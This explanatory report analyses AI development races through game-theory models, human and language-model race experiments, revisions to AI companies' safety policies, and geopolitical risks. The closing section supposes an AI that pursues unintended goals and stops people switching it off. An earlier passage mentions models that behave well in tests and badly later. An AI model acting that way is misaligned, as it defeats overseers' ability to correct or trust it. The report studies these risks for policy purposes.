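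The draft's other main finding is that safer technology can lead to more disasters. Just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster, states may deploy a weapon they would have held back when it was more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it causes a disaster less than about 17% of the time. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds off. Above 20%, the leader holds off as well, and the states use only the weaker version if they draw level. A research advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each use of the technology would be safer.

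This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any improvement is more likely to be a gain. Past a certain point, further improvements reduce the total risk however hostile the competitors are. The sudden jumps at 17% and 20% arise partly because the model has only three distinct levels of knowledge. Real governments would probably change their behaviour more gradually.

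### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues both use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as their leading example. In the summer of 1942, at secret meetings in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and end life on Earth. The physicists later found flaws in the calculations, but some stayed worried until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. They went ahead partly because the United States feared that Germany was building its own bomb.

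Some of the scientists took the question very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. In the models' terms, Compton thought a disaster would be much worse than a rival's victory, and he would have refused a substantial risk. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, thought there was no such risk. He said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, "I didn't believe it from the first minute", and pointed to unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

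The episode is therefore poor evidence that competition makes people accept great dangers, because the scientists went ahead after calculating that the danger was tiny. The German threat can't explain the test's timing either, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. A project of that size may keep going without a rival.

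Another observation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who draw on Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), fits the models better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nuclear scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive, and that safety received less attention relative to performance as funding soared.

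The example best illustrates the externality. A few people in one country judged a risk to everyone on Earth. Argentina and Sweden had as much to lose as the United States, but their governments could not check the calculations because they did not know anyone was making them.

### Where the models disagree

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival makes the leader reckless, while in the newer one by Stafford and colleagues, a close rival can be safer than a desperate one further back. The results differ because only the newer model lets teams wait. In the older one, teams choose their level of safety once and then race, so being evenly matched only tempts them to cut safety further. The newer model is more realistic in this respect, since AI labs can delay a release and learn more in the meantime. But it also assumes that racers can get a perfectly safe version if they wait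 long enough, and nobody knows whether that is possible for powerful AI. The draft's results stay broadly the same without that assumption.

The models also differ on whether a greater danger makes racers more cautious. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. In ordinary investment theory, a firm waits when a mistake would be expensive. But if a catastrophe would ruin both racers whichever one caused it, waiting gives no protection. Each racer would suffer the same loss whether it went first or second, so the loss does not affect its choice between them. Racers then deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do.

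Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, they race. At a middling risk, they may either race or hold back together, and at a high risk, racing is no longer stable. The worked game has the same pattern, with thresholds at 30% and 55%.

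These models differ on whether one racer's restraint changes what the other does. Tan examines a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. In the worked game, a racer whose rival is already hasty adds only four percentage points to the risk of disaster by being hasty too, so restraint seems almost pointless. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can see a rival pause and respond to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel and co-authors, goes further and models whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

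In older models, information about a rival often does harm because it reveals a close race, but when firms can respond to each other, openness makes restraint easier. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities undermine restraint, since a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. In its model, slow news of a rival's decision to stop can make it rational for neither firm ever to stop. Faster news has a drawback too, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. AI labs make new decisions every month, so models with repeated choices are probably the better guide, and they support letting labs see each other's capabilities.

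Sharing the research itself could help or do harm. Gan finds that if all labs published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Stafford and colleagues fear that openness would turn competitors with no hope of catching up into capable ones. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, so publication may bring more of the harm than of the benefit.

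### How realistic are the assumptions?

Most of these models have one prize and one winner. Critics writing for Lawfare object that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover on top. If they are right, losing matters less and racers have less reason to gamble. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* how much a smaller gap between winning and losing could matter. If every firm promised to give half of any enormous profits to causes that all of them valued fully, the effective enmity between them would halve. But behaviour in the models depends on what racers believe, so a government convinced that there is one prize will take the same risks even if there isn't.

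Another assumption in the models is that safety work slows development. It often does, since tests take time and use chips that could be training the next model. But a system that ignores its instructions is hard to sell and useless to a military, so some safety work also helps a lab win. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even slow a firm down, because the firm may delay its own release to learn from its rivals' experiments. The trade-off between safety and speed is probably sharpest for dangers that customers can't see, such as a model that behaves well in tests and badly later.

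The assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally makes racers look more careful than they may be. It is reasonable for a disaster that ignites the atmosphere, but less so for a stolen cyberweapon, which might do more damage in a poor country with weak defences than in the country that built it. If most of the damage falls elsewhere, so that a disaster leaves each of the two friendly racers in the earlier example with 0.7 instead of 0, haste against a careful rival yields 0.912, more than the 0.9 from mutual care. Haste is also the better reply to a hasty rival, so the racers' friendship no longer protects the outside country.

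Competitors may also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies care more than autocracies. In their model, a careful state lowers its own safety standards when it faces a careless rival.

Outside countries can still influence the race. A few make machines and chips that the racers need, and others could help one side or try to reduce the hostility between them. Stafford and colleagues consider whether outsiders should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull away, and think that reducing enmity may be better. Tan proposes making racers liable for the harm they cause. In the hostile version of the worked game, a fine of more than half the value of the prize would make mutual care stable, and a fine of more than about one and a half times that value would rule out mutual haste. The threat of a fine could deter a racer, but a true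 catastrophe might leave no court to collect it.

Some outside countries favor one side. Imagine an ally of one of two hostile racers that values a safe win by its patron at 0.9 and a safe win by the other side at 0.2. If both racers are careful, the ally's expected value is 0.55. If only its patron is hasty, this rises to 0.616, even with a 16% risk of disaster, so the ally has a reason to encourage its patron's haste. Once the other racer responds by being hasty too, the ally's expected value falls to 0.44.

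## Does competition make people and companies less careful in practice?

The formal models predict that rivalry will tempt people to cut corners on safety. Researchers have tested this with a simple race game, first with people and then with language models. Public records also show what AI companies promised about safety and how they later changed those promises.

### A race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited players online and paired them at random. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid a little more each round, whatever the rival did.

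The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had worked unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe work in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

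This table compares what players could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length of a race, with what they actually did:

| Maximum risk | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair of players would do far better if both stayed safe. But the best response to a rival who always stays safe is to be slightly less careful, because a single unsafe step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that step carries a risk of only 10%.

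Domingos and Han published their main predictions before they collected data. They expected players to choose safe work more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence the player's choices. The data supported neither prediction.

Players in the 10% group took more risks than the others, but that comparison is shaky because the groups differed in other ways. The 10% group was added later, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group.

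### What the players responded to

After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns. Patterns that researchers find this way are more likely to be due to chance than ones they predicted.

The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe work were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The odds were only about 1.3 times as high in the statistical model that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

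The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is even weaker, although the paper takes its title from this claim. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe work (p = 0.048), but the result was no longer significant when each player's first choice was left out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe work, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

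A more basic problem with Domingos and Han's experiment is that every player had a rival in every round. It can therefore show how people behave during a race, but not whether the race made them less careful. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People who gamble with £2 of their own might treat a stranger's safety differently.

According to Domingos and Han's review of older experiments, people often took greater risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning, though the effect depended on the details. These results fit the models' predictions about decisive races and competitors who are far behind. But the participants weren't developing anything that could harm other people.

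### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. The rate was 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Google Gemini models.

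A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's choices. When Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding rivals therefore didn't steadily increase the risk the way it usually does in the formal models. But the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is a weak test.

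Instructions had a far larger effect. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If an AI company lets software agents make some of its development decisions, how cautious those decisions are may depend mostly on the company's choice of model and instructions.

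It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues did not test the seven models they compared on the rules, but they did test another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. In another trial, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the choices depended partly on which letter meant "safe", so a model that seems careful may just be avoiding the word "unsafe".

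### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

AI companies have far more at stake than £2, and their decisions can harm bystanders. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

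Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for weakening a safety promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" to Business Insider. These statements are direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety promise, but a company may also prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a pause would cost it too much money.

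In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons:

- Unclear tests: its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but this doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials are more informative, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
- Politics: governments have been slow to act on AI safety and have become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
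- Difficulty: no company can meet some of the strictest requirements alone. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would also have faced unclear tests and skilled hackers. But it could have waited for the laboratory trials to finish, so the race probably made the problem of unclear tests worse. Money is another possible explanation. Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later, and a long pause would have hurt its revenue even if it had been the only AI company.

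The change weakened a promise, but it is harder to tell whether it made any model more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It also added some new obligations, including public reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its record of later changes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which adds little because any company is free to pause.

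Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has the lead |
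| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it has a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is arguably when countries outside the race would most want a delay. If Anthropic gains a clear lead and still doesn't delay when its safeguards are inadequate, competition was probably not the main reason for the change, contrary to Anthropic's explanation.

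### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

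The condition about overall risk may be less strict than it sounds, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add only a little danger, as in the worked game. Several companies could each meet the condition in turn while the total risk kept growing.

The exception also has a reasonable justification unrelated to winning the race. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same request may protect nobody and inconvenience legitimate users. The exception shows that OpenAI expects its rivals' behaviour to affect its own standards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered them.

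### Are companies testing less?

The public evidence that companies have shortened their safety tests is thin. The Decoder, in an article on OpenAI's revised framework, mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI has also automated part of its testing, and later models may have needed less new work because its staff had more experience. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how long each review took, what it covered and what it missed.

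Anthropic has published more detail about its own testing. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. The longer interval might make the tests better, or it might only reduce their number.

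Anthropic also narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to its models. The standard no longer required the company to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend on such thefts. That may be correct, but revising a standard just as the company has to meet it is bound to attract suspicion.

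Employees can see decisions that never appear in policy documents. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. This is one person's judgement, and employees who disagree have less reason to speak publicly, but Coxon could compare the two companies from experience.

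The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made a similar complaint about the pressure they face, suggesting that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's resignation. These appeals fit the prisoner's dilemma, but chief executives risk little by asking for a slowdown that may never happen.

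### Do the companies that are behind take more risks?

Companies in the same race differ in how careful they are, so competition doesn't explain everything. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. None of the three is among the leading American companies, so the grades fit the prediction that companies that are behind take more risks. But Meta also trails the leaders, and it rose from sixth place to fourth in the index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

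Smaller companies may score badly for simpler reasons, such as having fewer people to run tests and write reports. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute is also not neutral, since it campaigns on the dangers of AI and funded Han's research on competition and safety.

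The index also records that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, while Mistral and xAI were already seeking defence partnerships. The four may have feared losing contracts to rivals. But military work is also profitable, and the US government wanted it, so a company with no rivals might well have made the same choice.

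### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the campaign.

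Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the centre's three main charges:

- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

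More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Agreement among people with such different views is striking, but most of them have no inside knowledge of Anthropic. Some run or helped found other AI companies, so they may also have commercial reasons to criticise it.

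On the second charge, Anthropic did drop the commitments. But the claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is hard to accept, because Anthropic announced the new policy in a long public post that explained its reasons. Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement. The closest it has come to a defence is the argument in its February post that if a careful company stops alone, it may leave the frontier to careless ones.

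This same defence worries the critics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". In the race models, a company that thinks it is much safer than its rivals has high enmity, because it expects a rival's victory to be far worse than its own. It could then take large risks to win while sincerely believing it was protecting the world. The danger would then come partly from the company's beliefs about its rivals, not only from their behaviour.

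### Evidence of restraint

Companies do sometimes accept disadvantages for the sake of caution. Anthropic limited some of the AI research skills of its Fable 5.2 model during training, including its ability to write the low-level code that runs on AI chips. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that users complained. One was so annoyed that he built a tool to send his research work automatically to rival models. Companies have also limited the release of models with strong hacking skills.

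A racing company should try to avoid losing customers to a rival, so the Fable case counts against the simplest version of the race argument. But a company might also withhold these skills to protect its lead, since the people most affected are those who use Claude to build AI, and some of them are Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic put safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place in May 2025 under its old policy, without waiting for its rivals, and later judged that they had come at "reasonable costs". Competition didn't prevent the company from acting alone in this case, but because the costs were modest, the case doesn't show what a company would do if caution meant losing its position at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with some decisions that came at substantial cost but still judges its safety culture inadequate.

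Safety can also help a company compete. Critics who accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff imply that the reputation is worth money. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering, the largest ever, though its products and growth surely attracted investors too. The commercial incentive is weaker for dangers that customers can't see.

Companies have copied each other's caution too. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies later added filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons. Players in the experiment were also more likely to switch to safe work after a rival had chosen it.

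Companies that face the same public worries may adopt similar policies without copying each other, and writing a framework is a smaller burden than delaying a product. Legal requirements are now another possible reason for the similarity, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. These laws came too late to explain the frameworks of 2023, although companies may already have expected regulation.

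Such rules could make a company's caution depend less on what its rivals do. But Mistral came last in the safety index, which suggests that a leading regulator nearby is not enough to make a company careful.

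## What are the worst outcomes for countries that take no part?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues warned the United States that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers. A rival could overtake the United States, the competition could start a war, or people could lose control of the technology. Brazil and Japan have no lead to lose, so the first danger for them is that a foreign state, friendly or not, becomes too powerful to refuse. War and loss of control would hurt them in much the same way as the countries in the race, but Brazil and Japan would have had less chance to prevent either.

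Any of these could be a catastrophe, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

### How a small lead could become permanent

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, predict what states would do if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement stopped them from building dangerous systems. They reason as follows:

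1. AI takes over the main work of AI research.
2. The state with the best AI now also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing.
3. The lead turns into an overwhelming military advantage.
4. The race ends with one superpower dominating everyone, with a rival attacking to prevent this, or with the AI escaping human control.

Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, so these conclusions suit its cause. But the argument depends mainly on whether leads grow and whether they bring military power.

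Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain why leads might grow. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. At that pace, the 93 days that separate the best open-weight model from the frontier would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's speed.

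A country that never raced would then be unable to resist the winner's demands about trade, territory or its own laws. A lone developer could also gain this power, but racing makes it more likely that a state gains it hastily and thinks of AI as a weapon from the start.

### Would the lead be decisive?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome this kind of deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them before they reached their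 targets.

In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, because nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its moves at random and in secret. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by smugglers or an underwater drone.

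Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that people can judge the limits of what a superintelligence could do. They compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits to having no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but considers such powers fanciful. A government can hardly plan against an opponent that can do anything, so Fearon's approach is more useful for policy even if it misses some of the danger.

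Most outside countries could be at risk whichever side of this dispute is right, because only seven of them have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from opponents without such weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that would let a state subdue its adversaries without overcoming nuclear deterrence. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The United States and China might therefore still deter each other even when either could overpower Indonesia. Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear weapons, which may protect them from Russia or China but not from the United States.

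Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders on the battlefield, since attackers have to cross open ground. This would help a country that could buy or build good defensive drones. But a dominant state might not need to invade if it could turn off the other country's electricity.

### Would the lead last?

Hackers and spies may steal the leader's technology for a rival before the leader can use its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out a rival superpower's hackers and spies is implausible, partly because the necessary secrecy would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

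A new weapon also takes time to build. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of small decisions by people who may disagree. Rivals could use the delay to respond.

These are good reasons to doubt that one state would dominate the world for long. But a stolen model is of little use without the compute to run it, so theft would more likely produce two dominant states than 190 equal ones. Outside countries would still be better off with two dominant states than with one, because they could bargain with both.

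AI might also stop improving before it can automate research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes no firm prediction for this case but lists new weapons, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power among the risks. If companies from the superpowers automated much of a middle power's economy, its government would lose diplomatic leverage even without superintelligence.

### A war to stop the winner

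Rendall and colleagues describe several ways that racing could lead to war. Armed forces that automate more of their decisions leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two rivals could each expect to win a war. And a state that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now.

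In the model by Amadori, Alfour and their co-authors, preventive war is most likely when everyone can see who is winning, because a government that knows it will soon lose permanently has one last chance to stop the leader. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating for a related reason. The race is attractive if the winner is expected to gain a decisive military advantage, but that expectation also gives the loser a reason to attack.

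Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in her contribution to the RAND collection. She believes the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Faster and more visible progress would shorten that period. Advanced AI could then help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that fewer crises escalated through misunderstanding.

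Kreps's argument and the Amadori model reach different conclusions partly because they deal with different kinds of information. A government is reassured by evidence that a rival doesn't plan to attack, but not by evidence that the rival will soon be unbeatable. Kreps also assumes that governments can observe each other's progress reasonably well, whereas a race gives them reasons to hide it. Her argument therefore supports openness better than it supports speed.

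There are several reasons to think that neither superpower would start such a war. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that China might be content to copy American companies' breakthroughs. These reasons would be weaker if leaders saw AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to avoid permanent defeat.

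Taiwan is the most likely place for the rivalry to turn violent. The race makes the island's chip factories more valuable to both sides. But China claimed the island long before anyone made AI chips there, so a war over it wouldn't necessarily be a result of the race.

A war over Taiwan could harm even countries that had not taken a side. Japan and the Philippines host American forces near the island and could come under attack in the first days. Kenya and Brazil are far from the fighting, but they would run short of chips if Taiwan's factories closed, and shipping and trade with the United States and China would suffer. If the war became nuclear, smoke from burning cities could damage harvests on every continent.

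### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so the two world wars supplied most of the cases.

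In a 1983 reply, Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars followed no such build-up. Michael Horn's thesis *Arms Races and the International System* (1987) introduced another measure, which compares a state's military spending with its own long-term trend, and found support for a link between arms races and war. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) compared the rival measures and also concluded that disputes were more likely to become wars when both sides were arming quickly, but found that nuclear weapons made escalation less likely.

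The record is mixed partly because there have been few wars between major powers, so a handful of cases can change the result. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because states that expect to fight buy more weapons, and the same quarrel may cause both the arms race and the war.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI. They measure spending on armed forces, while AI companies spend mostly on commercial products. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, so they are among the cases where the link between arms races and war is weakest. On the other hand, no earlier arms race offered the winner an advantage that might end the competition for good. The evidence suggests that racing makes war somewhat more likely, particularly when the rivals already have a dispute, but it can't support a numerical estimate.

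### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to destroy a country after it attacks. MAIM would instead stop a dangerous project before it succeeded, and it could begin with mild measures:

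- Spying on AI developers through their phones and internal messages.
- Secretly corrupting training data, damaging chips or making a training run fail.
- Openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
- Bombing data centres or the power plants that serve them.
- Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. No one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. If the threat worked, outside countries would be much safer from both a dominant superpower and a runaway AI, without having to wait for a treaty.

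The arrangement could be much worse for a country that hosts the targets. Suppose an American company trained a powerful model at a data centre in Malaysia. China might be more tempted to bomb that building than one in Texas, because the risk of nuclear retaliation would be lower. Malaysia's government might not know what the company was training. If China disabled a power plant instead, nearby homes and hospitals could also lose electricity.

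Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that attackers can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Inspection would help most countries that host data centres. The United States and China could realistically build on remote sites, but Singapore has none.

Chip plants are also possible targets. Hendrycks and colleagues mention insiders tampering with them, and Mueller includes them among the facilities that a preventive attack might hit. Damage to a leading plant in Taiwan would slow AI projects and the production of many other goods around the world. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more chips in Western countries to reduce the West's dependence on Taiwan. This would make Taiwan a less valuable target but also give other countries less reason to defend it.

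MAIM is far from certain to work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a rival's AI programme, and most of the alternatives risk a wider war. Mueller and two RAND colleagues note that a state already losing the race might accept losing its own weaker programme if it could cripple the leader's. Threats of retaliation are also less convincing when the victim can't prove who attacked. Small, deniable attacks are the easiest to carry out, but they may not do enough damage to stop anyone.

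Deterrence also requires the superpowers to agree on what would count as a bid for dominance. Amadori and colleagues warn that it may stay unclear whether superintelligence is possible until relations have broken down or someone has built an uncontrollable system. Until then, one government could regard a training run as routine while another saw it as a reason to attack.

### Losing control

Racing gives researchers less time to learn how to control powerful AI. It also encourages developers to cut corners on safety, as the race models predict, and makes rivals less willing to share safety research. The result could be a system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Even without malice, it might take resources that people need, or stop them from switching it off because it couldn't achieve its goals if they did.

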